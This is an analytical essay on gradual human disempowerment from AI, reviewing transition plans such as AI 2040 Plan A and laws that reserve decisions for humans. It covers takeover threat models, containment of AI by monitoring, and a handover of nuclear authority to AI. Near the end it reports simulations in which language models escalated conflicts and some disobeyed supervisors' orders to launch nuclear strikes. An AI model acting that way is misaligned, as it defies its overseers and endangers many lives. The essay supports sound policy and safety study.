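# Provisions against gradual human disempowerment that AI transition plans could include

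## What gradual disempowerment is and what a provision against it must do

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as institutions stop needing human work and consent. As artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over jobs, official posts and creative work, people lose the leverage that their usefulness gave them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone misusing one.

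Most work on the dangers of advanced AI concerns either takeover, in which AI systems seize control against their developers' wishes, or misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm, such as by building weapons or attacking computer networks. A transition plan is a published proposal for how society should get from today's AI to superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Such a plan could prevent both takeover and misuse and still leave people without influence. A provision against gradual disempowerment is a concrete rule, institution or tool that a plan could adopt to prevent this loss of influence. Examples include a law that reserves certain decisions for humans and a regular payment to citizens out of AI profits.

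*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the argument in January 2025. A shorter version, the *Position* paper (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them unintentionally, because the institutions cannot run without people. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

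Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. So people earn money by working, and their spending creates demand for what they like. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer has earned money doing something useful for somebody else.

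States have also needed people. Governments rely on taxes from their citizens' earnings, and they govern through officials, police and soldiers who can refuse orders. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security forces. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. Culture has depended on people as well, which limited how harmful it could become, because an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them.

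AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sums to do and why. AI systems increasingly do both. If they come to do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, most income will no longer go to workers, and their wants will no longer direct what the economy produces. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by economists, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that the worry was mistaken.

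Competition speeds all this up. Once AI makes better and faster decisions, a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers owe human staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but almost nothing comparable for AI. People who expect their profession to vanish stop training for it, which increases the need for AI to replace them. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which a corporate board overrules its AI advisers and the share price plummets because the AI strategy was better.

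When one institution fails, the remaining healthy ones may not be able to correct it. The state can rein in the market, and public opinion can rein in the state, but anyone with enough resources can influence them too. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and a government that lived on taxes from those companies would have less reason to take the citizens' side. In this way, people who lose influence over the economy can also lose influence over politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible, and in the worst case could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that a civilization no longer under human influence might put to other uses.

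### Relative and absolute disempowerment

A family that lives on dividends from AI companies in a very fast-growing economy could be disempowered in two ways. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the family is richer than its grandparents were, but its spending is a vanishingly small share of the total. Most economic activity goes into building and running computing infrastructure for purposes no human chose, and nothing the family buys or votes for changes that. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid the family for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing prices rise faster than the dividends, and the family struggles to meet basic needs even though the economy appears wealthy.

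Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity, since GDP would be growing and incomes might be too. A provision that only raises incomes may delay absolute disempowerment for a long time while doing nothing about relative disempowerment.

People often delegate decisions without losing power, because they can still change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes the structural problem from situational disempowerment, in which an individual user comes away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Provisions in a transition plan mainly concern the structural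 problem.

### Is the risk real?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power in this way, and he considers misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, the greater danger. The sceptical case is that shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, and if AI systems faithfully serve the people who control them, each of those people can use AI to keep it without large-scale coordination. On this view, an AI can run a company without humans losing power, so long as humans decide who gets to spend the profits. If AI systems do not serve people faithfully, the problem is misalignment, which most of the remedies proposed against gradual disempowerment would do little to address.

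A defender of the argument can answer by imagining two groups that compete, each with its own AI. The first tells its AI to gain as much power as it can. The second gives its AI the same goal, on condition that the group's humans stay in charge. The condition puts the second group at a disadvantage, so the winner is the group that never asked for its humans to stay in control. Sceptics reply that the second group's AI can compete in exactly the same way and then let its humans decide what to do with what it gains, so the condition is almost no disadvantage once alignment works.

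The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether keeping humans in charge takes a one-off effort, when developers learn to align AI, or is a disadvantage in every later round of competition. Observation cannot settle this yet, because it concerns AI systems that do not exist. Even if the sceptics are completely right that some humans will keep power, a handful of owners could hold all of it, so provisions that spread income, ownership or political voice would still matter.

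Another objection, which 80,000 Hours lists, is that advanced AI will help people navigate the problem if humanity avoids the other dangers first. A well-aligned adviser would presumably warn a minister or a voter that their influence was slipping. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people might notice and still fail to stop it. A government that tries to protect its citizens' economic position will face companies that have grown rich by replacing those citizens with AI and can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and opinion. This answer is convincing about warnings but less so about coordination, because AI that can warn people could also help them bargain and organize. Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in tools of that kind.

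Humans may formally keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, but they could still lose influence over the state. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, offers the reassurance that humans will keep these powers. But elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law. A state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or military service would also lose less by ignoring how they voted.

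*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different premise, that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did a large share of skilled work, the mechanism would stall too. This is a fair point about how likely the scenario is, but it gives little help in writing a transition plan, which covers what to do if progress continues. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

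Surveys of experts help only a little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or global democratic collapse.

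One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers both people handing key decisions to AI and AI decisions that diminish human control. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, nor among the five chosen most often when all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three that worried them most. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave it an average probability of between 5% and 10% of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

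That result does not settle how serious a risk gradual disempowerment is. Five years is a short window for a slow process, and Saeri and colleagues caution that their severity scale may suit security threats better than gradual social and economic change. The survey also splits the subject across categories. Power centralization and "inequality & unemployment" overlap with it considerably, and for each of them the probability of catastrophe stayed at 11% even with pragmatic mitigations. One expert on loss of agency kept a 5% chance of catastrophe in the mitigated scenario because cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. The estimates may also be too high, since people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with proven track records do.

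### What could be done about it

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses into four groups.

1. Measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.
2. Limiting AI influence. This group includes mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and social norms against AI that is too autonomous.
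3. Strengthening human influence, through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, AI delegates that speak for individuals, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining.
4. Aligning whole systems. This is a research programme more than a policy, and it asks how a civilization of interacting humans and AI systems could go on serving human values at all.

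"Gradual Disempowerment" states that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. It predicts that limits on AI influence will serve "mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps also as steps towards more lasting measures. Strengthening human influence carries a different risk, because institutions that people can steer more easily may still serve them badly. A direct democracy, for example, might be more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes that AI had already caused.

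### Four tests for a provision

Kulveit and colleagues raise these points as concerns and do not score individual policies. Four of the concerns can easily be turned into tests, but doing so goes beyond their argument.

The evasion test measures how much someone would gain by getting round the provision. Limits on AI usually sacrifice some value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. If a law required a human to approve every loan, a bank could technically comply by paying one employee to click "approve" several thousand times a day, which would defeat the law's purpose. The incentive also grows as AI improves, because the gap widens between what AI could do alone and what it does under human supervision. A rule that firms tolerate this year may therefore be well worth evading in five years.

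A provision passes the lone-country test if one country can adopt it without waiting for others. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence and others do not, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones whose citizens have lost the most influence. A tool that helps a city consult its residents hardly reduces competitiveness, so any country could adopt it now. A ban on letting AI make business decisions might reduce competitiveness a great deal, and would probably need an international agreement to last.

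Burden shifting means protecting people in one system by making them more dependent on another. State redistribution is the standard example. If AI takes over most paid work and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI, people have an income again, but they depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their earnings. This gives the government leverage over them, so the economic problem becomes a political one. The burden test is to identify where a provision moves the dependence and what protects people there. Hardly any provision will pass cleanly, since almost every rule needs somebody to enforce it, so it is more useful to compare better and worse places to put the burden.

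The obsolescence test is whether a provision still works once human labour has little value. A strike hurts an employer because output stops. When AI can do the work, output continues, and every right that workers have won by threatening to strike loses its backing. Legal entitlements, such as a vote or a share in a fund, do not depend directly on anyone's usefulness as a worker, but they do depend on the state continuing to honour them. A provision that relies on the state instead of on labour can therefore do well on obsolescence and badly on burden shifting.

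A provision that fails the obsolescence test may still be worth including. People may have more leverage now, while institutions still need their work, than they will later. A rule that holds for ten years could give them time to use that leverage to secure more durable protection. A plan that relies on such a rule should specify what is meant to replace it and when.

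## What published transition plans already provide

One of the most detailed transition plans so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended either in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. *Plan A* describes what the group thinks should happen instead, through a year-by-year story in which the US government makes good decisions, other countries follow their own interests, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would.

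The authors seem to worry more about takeover than about gradual disempowerment. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six of them, including Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that all humans would lose power gradually. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, ranked five dangers of superintelligence in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He put loss of control over AI first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors. But his account of job losses is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since he expects governments to care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

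### The deal with China

Plan A depends on an agreement between the US and China that neither side can break unnoticed. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is giving his own opinion, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then track down existing chips through customer records and the heavy power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries monitor.

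Kokotajlo sums up the deal in four principles: buy time, make research transparent, diffuse AI broadly, and keep progress reversible. Buying time means banning intelligence explosions, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same research faster. Transparency means companies publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Diffusion means letting companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. Reversibility means that if the deal collapses, both sides lose the chips they have added since signing it. For instance, the US might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed.

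In the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession, the two countries stop making it more capable for several years. At that level, developers can still contain AI even if they can't fully trust it, but it can also do almost everybody's job. So the pause protects people from takeover just as the economy stops depending on their work, and the scenario needs other ways to protect their influence.

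### The growth cap and the Citizen's Dividend

In the scenario, the AI workforce grows as fast as factories can produce chips and robots, so it can double once or twice a year. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33. Growth that fast could upset the balance between countries. Alexander points out that if the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US economy would be about nine times as big as China's after ten years.

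Governments therefore agree to limit growth to about one doubling a year. They do this through cap-and-trade, fixing the total amount of robots and compute (the computing power AI runs on) and requiring companies to hold tradable permits for their share. Kokotajlo doesn't count this cap among the plan's core principles, but it funds the main provision for citizens.

That provision is the Citizen's Dividend, a regular payment to all American adults. Most of the permit fees go towards it, according to a passage quoted in *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, an article on the investment site Webull. The article puts the payment at $45,000 a person in 2032, rising to $1 million by 2035. Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, but he adjusts his figures for a steep fall in prices, which may explain some of the difference. By 2036–37, 8% of Americans have paid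 work, down from about 62% in 2027.

Alexander's payment grows 64-fold in two years, although the cap would let the economy only quadruple. Some of the gap may come from the price adjustment, and some from permit fees taking a growing share of income. The amounts are probably best treated as illustrations.

The dividend's advantage over a fixed payment is that the scenario ties it to the production of compute, so people's incomes rise with the AI economy. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s and the dividend raises the average person's real wealth by about as much. A family living on such a dividend might keep its share of total spending, which would protect it from one part of relative disempowerment. But an average can also rise when a few owners take most of the gains, so the footnote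 doesn't show that a typical family would keep up.

The dividend is also a clear case of burden shifting, because permit fees from AI and robot companies replace taxes on wages. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread on LessWrong, a reader asked whether the US government could decide not to pay the dividend. Under Plan A, only politics could stop the government from withholding it.

### How citizens keep their influence

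Citizens in the scenario still vote, and they have much better information than voters have today. Kokotajlo hopes the dividend and the tools that supply this information will together preserve people's economic and political power, and ideally strengthen it.

The most important tool is an honest AI adviser that forecasts well. It could tell voters that a campaign was misleading them, or warn them, while they could still act, that they were losing influence. In Alexander's account, these advisers also create the political will for Plan A's domestic policies, because voters and politicians come to trust AI forecasts of what would happen otherwise, such as mass poverty.

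Very persuasive AI could undo this, so Kokotajlo also favours bans on what he calls superpersuasion. The US and China could agree not to train AI to be especially persuasive, or could require models to refuse to help with political advertising. A reader in the LessWrong thread worried that giving everyone an adviser would only lead to AIs trying to persuade other AIs. It isn't obvious that the voter's AI would win that contest.

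Other tools let citizens watch their leaders. Reliable lie detectors appear in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to use them when answering questions about their past conduct and plans. Research transparency lets outsiders check whether a company or a president has secretly trained AI to be loyal to them. Privacy-preserving audits limit surveillance by having an AI agent search a person's data to answer one legally permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, then report the answer and delete itself. Kokotajlo admits that lie detectors could make things worse if powerful people used them to root out potential whistleblowers but never took the tests themselves.

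None of these tools depends on anyone's labour, so they do well on the obsolescence test. But they mostly provide knowledge. An adviser can warn voters that the government is about to cut the dividend, and they can vote against the cut, but they can't go on strike. That may be enough as long as elections decide who governs. The size of the payment also helps, because people who receive a million dollars a year can save some of it and depend less on the next payment. But if elections no longer decide who governs, Plan A has little to replace the leverage workers used to have.

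When an interviewer asked whether transparency would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said that it wouldn't be enough. He claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the other plans his group considered, but he doesn't promise that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

### The handover to AI

Plan A succeeds if superintelligence arrives only after researchers have learned to align it, and no single company or country controls it. Success also includes deliberately transferring authority to AI around 2040. Alexander divides government into two layers. Trusted AIs take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Humans keep the policy layer, which covers day-to-day decisions. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

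Kokotajlo stresses that this handover is a choice. In the scenario, governments choose it because researchers have solved the relevant problems, and the pause could continue if those problems were still unsolved. One reader in the LessWrong thread doubted that humanity would still have a choice after ten years alongside millions of human-level AIs. The reply was that strict monitoring could contain AI up to about that level, and that if it couldn't, governments would need to pause earlier.

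This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AIs would seize power, but it doesn't address the slower possibility that AIs obey every instruction while doing nearly all the work of governing, until ministers no longer know how to manage without them. Another reader seems to have had this possibility in mind when asking whether disempowerment had already happened by 2031, nine years before the formal handover.

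It is also unclear whether people could ever take the authority back. An AI that can block a coup can presumably also block an attempt to remove it. Alexander hopes for systems that researchers can prove to be aligned, or "at least corrigible", meaning that they accept correction from humans. Corrigible AI would let people reverse the handover, but it might also let a would-be dictator reverse it, and stopping would-be dictators is a large part of the reason for the handover. A handover to AI that people can't remove might count as permanent disempowerment, in the sense used in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, even if everything else in Plan A went well.

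The epilogue, set after superintelligence, gives everyone a tradable share in the resources of outer space. A co-author wrote in the thread that by this stage people should "mostly be handing off to the AIs" on hard philosophical questions. The worry about relative disempowerment came up again when one reader responded with an essay whose title is a plea not to normalize a permanent underclass, even a rich one.

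The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. According to Lawfare, he has already changed his estimate of how likely adoption is. These estimates leave out the outcome that matters most here, in which citizens gradually lose influence without any catastrophe.

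### Politics and markets

Several critics think that Plan A takes too much for granted about politics. In a long comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argues that the scenario depends on political leaders accepting by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. The commenter also asks why a worried government would leave AI companies in private hands. Nationalization has precedents, many voters dislike the companies, and a candidate who promised to take them over could win more support than any rival with a more moderate policy. A government that owned the AI companies would control both the AI and the money for the dividend, and people outside it would have little power to object.

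China's leaders pose a similar problem. A reader in the LessWrong thread pointed out that the deal might make the average Chinese citizen much richer while weakening the small group who would have to sign it. The reply was that these leaders would otherwise probably lose the race to the US, which would put them in far greater danger. That may explain why they would sign, but not why they would keep sharing power or wealth with citizens whose work they no longer needed.

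Ordinary administrative problems could also defeat the plan. Another reader imagined an American AI regulator with 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they were concerned about an ocean data centre harming fish. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method and rivals copy it. The regulator takes months to get the president's attention, and by then everyone is using the method. The example is about technical safety, but a regulator this slow would probably struggle even more to notice a gradual loss of human influence, because no single test result would raise the alarm. A later comment in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* adds that even when evidence appears, the people in charge can still explain it away.

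The authors accept some of this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that an attempt at Plan A would fail to achieve its authors' goals and would destroy things the critic values. In a reply, one of Plan A's authors said the group had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen very little. Apart from transparency and the threat to destroy each other's new chips, countries would have to "muddle through" case by case. The author offered to adopt a better system of international governance if anyone proposed one. Kokotajlo, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even though politicians may not listen.

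The argument about markets is less developed. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objected that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls the plan "extremely iterative" and argues that without the plan, companies will choose "what the market wants" over what is safer or better for society. This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. But Plan A also relies on competition. It prevents a monopoly by helping more companies in more countries reach the frontier, and each of them will still lose business if it keeps humans in jobs that AI does better. The growth cap limits the total number of AIs and robots, but it doesn't reduce the pressure on any one firm to replace its staff. It might even increase that pressure if firms need to get as much as possible out of expensive permits.

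Some readers in the LessWrong thread thought the problem had already begun. One pointed to shrinking entry-level work and to students collecting credentials from their first year at university to compete for the jobs that remained. The same reader thought that even a safe and slow transition leaves open what role people will have once experience stops being an advantage. Plan A provides money and a vote, but mostly leaves people to work out the rest themselves.

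### Plans that stop earlier

Other plans would stop AI before it could replace nearly everyone. The AI Futures Project also describes one of these, Plan S, in which governments ban new AI models but let companies keep using existing ones. Kokotajlo thinks even this would change the world about as much as the internet did, spread over two decades. People would presumably keep far more of their jobs than under Plan A, and therefore more of their leverage.

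A reader in the LessWrong thread preferred something similar for this kind of reason. The reader would stop general AI progress as soon as possible, allow narrow uses such as drug development, and let the AI of 2026 spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years. The reader argued that even a million dollars' worth of goods a year for everyone would not make up for the problems of a nearly jobless society. The paper treats Plan S as a serious proposal that might even be better than its own. Its main objection is that the agreement would probably break down eventually, and a new race would start with the old problems still unsolved.

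Treaty-centred plans are meant to make a halt last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It restricts chips made with processes of 28 nanometres or smaller, which includes fairly old technology. Plans of this type succeed if nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Such a treaty would mean giving up many useful applications of AI and the US lead in the technology, and its enforcement powers could help an authoritarian government. While the treaty held, it could protect people's influence because institutions would still need them. However, it could do badly on the evasion test, because a country gains more by hiding chips when everyone else has fewer.

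Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and have them build powerful tools for people instead. Governments would cap the compute used to train and run AI, and would hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. If the plan succeeded, humans would still run things, with much better tools. This addresses gradual disempowerment more directly than Plan A does, since a firm can't hand control to a tool that needs an operator. But one operator with good tools may replace fifty colleagues, and firms would have a strong incentive to make their tools a little more autonomous every year.

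*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought, is more a list of problems to prepare for than a programme with stages. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make many decisions quickly that would be hard to reverse. Some of these decisions will come up before anyone has a trustworthy superintelligence to ask, so they want people to start preparing now to make them well, including by using AI to improve collective decision-making. Plan A has the same hope for its AI advisers, but unlike this paper, it includes a deal that gives voters ten years to learn to use them.

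The most recent of these plans, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. It aims to slow development enough to manage its dangers. Evaluators with real access could also tell the public what values a company was training into its models. But these three steps alone would not give people who have lost their jobs to AI an income or a say.

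Plan A is the most specific of these plans about income, while Aguirre's deals most directly with keeping humans in charge of the work itself. The table lists the provisions by type, including those that would protect people only as a side effect.

| Type of provision | Plan A | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | Humans keep day-to-day policy after the handover, but AI has the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons | Aguirre would keep AI as a tool that people operate; Plan S and the draft treaty would delay any handover |
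| Deliberation and bargaining | Honest AI advisers, limits on AI persuasion, lie detectors for politicians | MacAskill and Moorhouse support AI tools for collective decision-making |
| Redistribution | A Citizen's Dividend from permit fees, tied to the production of compute | Plan S and the draft treaty would let more people go on earning wages, as a side effect |
| Automated organizations | The cap on compute and robots limits their total capacity | Aguirre would cap compute and impose strict liability for highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI; Plan S would let firms automate only with existing models |

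## Laws that reserve decisions for a human

Plan A leaves day-to-day policy to humans, and Aguirre would keep a person in charge of every powerful AI tool. Lawmakers have already tried the same idea on a smaller scale. In Europe, people have a limited right to have a human make decisions about matters such as their credit. From July 2027, California will bar employers from leaving dismissals entirely to software. The US has also said it will keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. These rules offer some of the best evidence so far on whether a law can keep people in charge of decisions that machines could make alone.

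### The European right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A refused loan or a rejected job application would usually count. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organization can still automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, and can give their side and contest the result.

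Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't reserve any decision for a human outright. A bank can let software refuse loans, provided an exception applies and a person reviews the refusal if the customer contests it. National data protection authorities enforce the rule and can fine an organization up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can also sue.

Article 22 covers only decisions that rest "solely" on software, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee glance at the output. Under European regulators' 2018 guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have been fairly strict too. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber cut off drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Later that year, in a case about the German credit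 agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so having a bank clerk sign off on whatever the score implies doesn't take the process outside Article 22.

The UK's reformed version of the GDPR counts a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). But the reform also lets organizations automate many more decisions than before, as long as people can challenge the results afterwards.

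The EU may loosen its rule as well. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under its version of Article 22, a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. A draft circulated among national governments in early 2026 appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

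The governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Until they reach a deal, the original Article 22 applies. But the episode is a warning for anyone who wants to include such a right in a transition plan, because a proposal to cut red tape was enough to reopen it.

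### The AI Act's duty to allow oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they run. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, education, policing and border control. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

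Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking either set of duties.

Neither article requires the overseer to decide anything. A company could let a system decide thousands of cases a day while a trained employee watched a dashboard and never intervened. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border agencies if they consider it disproportionate.

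These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Regulators therefore haven't yet been able to enforce Article 14, and nobody knows how strictly they will interpret it.

### California's limit on firing by software

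California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision, for instance by checking personnel files or interviewing witnesses. A reviewer who finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading can block its use. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and name a human contact.

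The law covers public and private employers and defines automated decision systems broadly. Productivity scores, attendance trackers and customer ratings could all qualify, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Employees can't sue directly under it, though National Law Review expects some to try through another California statute that lets workers bring labour claims on the state's behalf. Once somebody shows that an employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This strengthens the law because the employer holds nearly all the records.

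The penalty is only $500 per violation. A company that dismissed 1,000 people without any review would owe $500,000 if the state caught every case, which a large employer might accept in exchange for a much smaller personnel department. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which could raise the total. Since the law doesn't define "primarily", an employer could argue that a manager treated the software's score as one factor among several.

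A more serious weakness is that the reviewer can corroborate the decision with the same data that the software used. Suppose a warehouse scanner breaks, and the system records a worker as idle for 40 minutes and recommends dismissal. The reviewer opens the log, sees the 40 idle minutes, and confirms the dismissal. The employer has probably complied with the law, yet nobody has asked the worker what happened. The bill's June version would have made this harder by requiring the reviewer to carry out an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

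The law is also narrower than a 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Unions can waive the new law if their contract includes its own protection from algorithmic management. That may work well while employers need union members, but a union whose members are easy to replace might trade the protection away for something more urgent.

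Even a perfectly enforced SB 947 would not stop an employer from replacing all its employees with software, because it would only stop software from choosing which ones to dismiss. Another law from the same session, SB 951, covers that situation but only requires disclosure. When automation causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice must name the jobs and the type of technology involved, and the state will publish summaries. Those summaries could help people measure disempowerment, the first of Kulveit and colleagues' four groups of responses.

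### Human control of nuclear weapons

The US commitment on nuclear weapons comes closer to reserving a decision entirely. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Congress then stated in its defence authorization act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

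None of these commitments provides for penalties or inspections. A president can replace a posture review, and the agreement with Xi was a joint statement, not a treaty. But few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war without them, so the people these commitments bind have their own reasons to keep them. The commitments therefore do better on the evasion test than rules about hiring or lending.

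Recent experiments give more reasons to reserve military decisions for humans. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), describes simulations in which language models played military and political leaders. All five models in a 2024 study escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

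The harder problem is that the human may depend on AI for the information behind a decision. The US military wants to connect its sensors and commanders in a single network, with AI organizing the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the plan includes nuclear command and control. A president could personally make every launch decision and still depend on AI for the evidence that an attack was under way.

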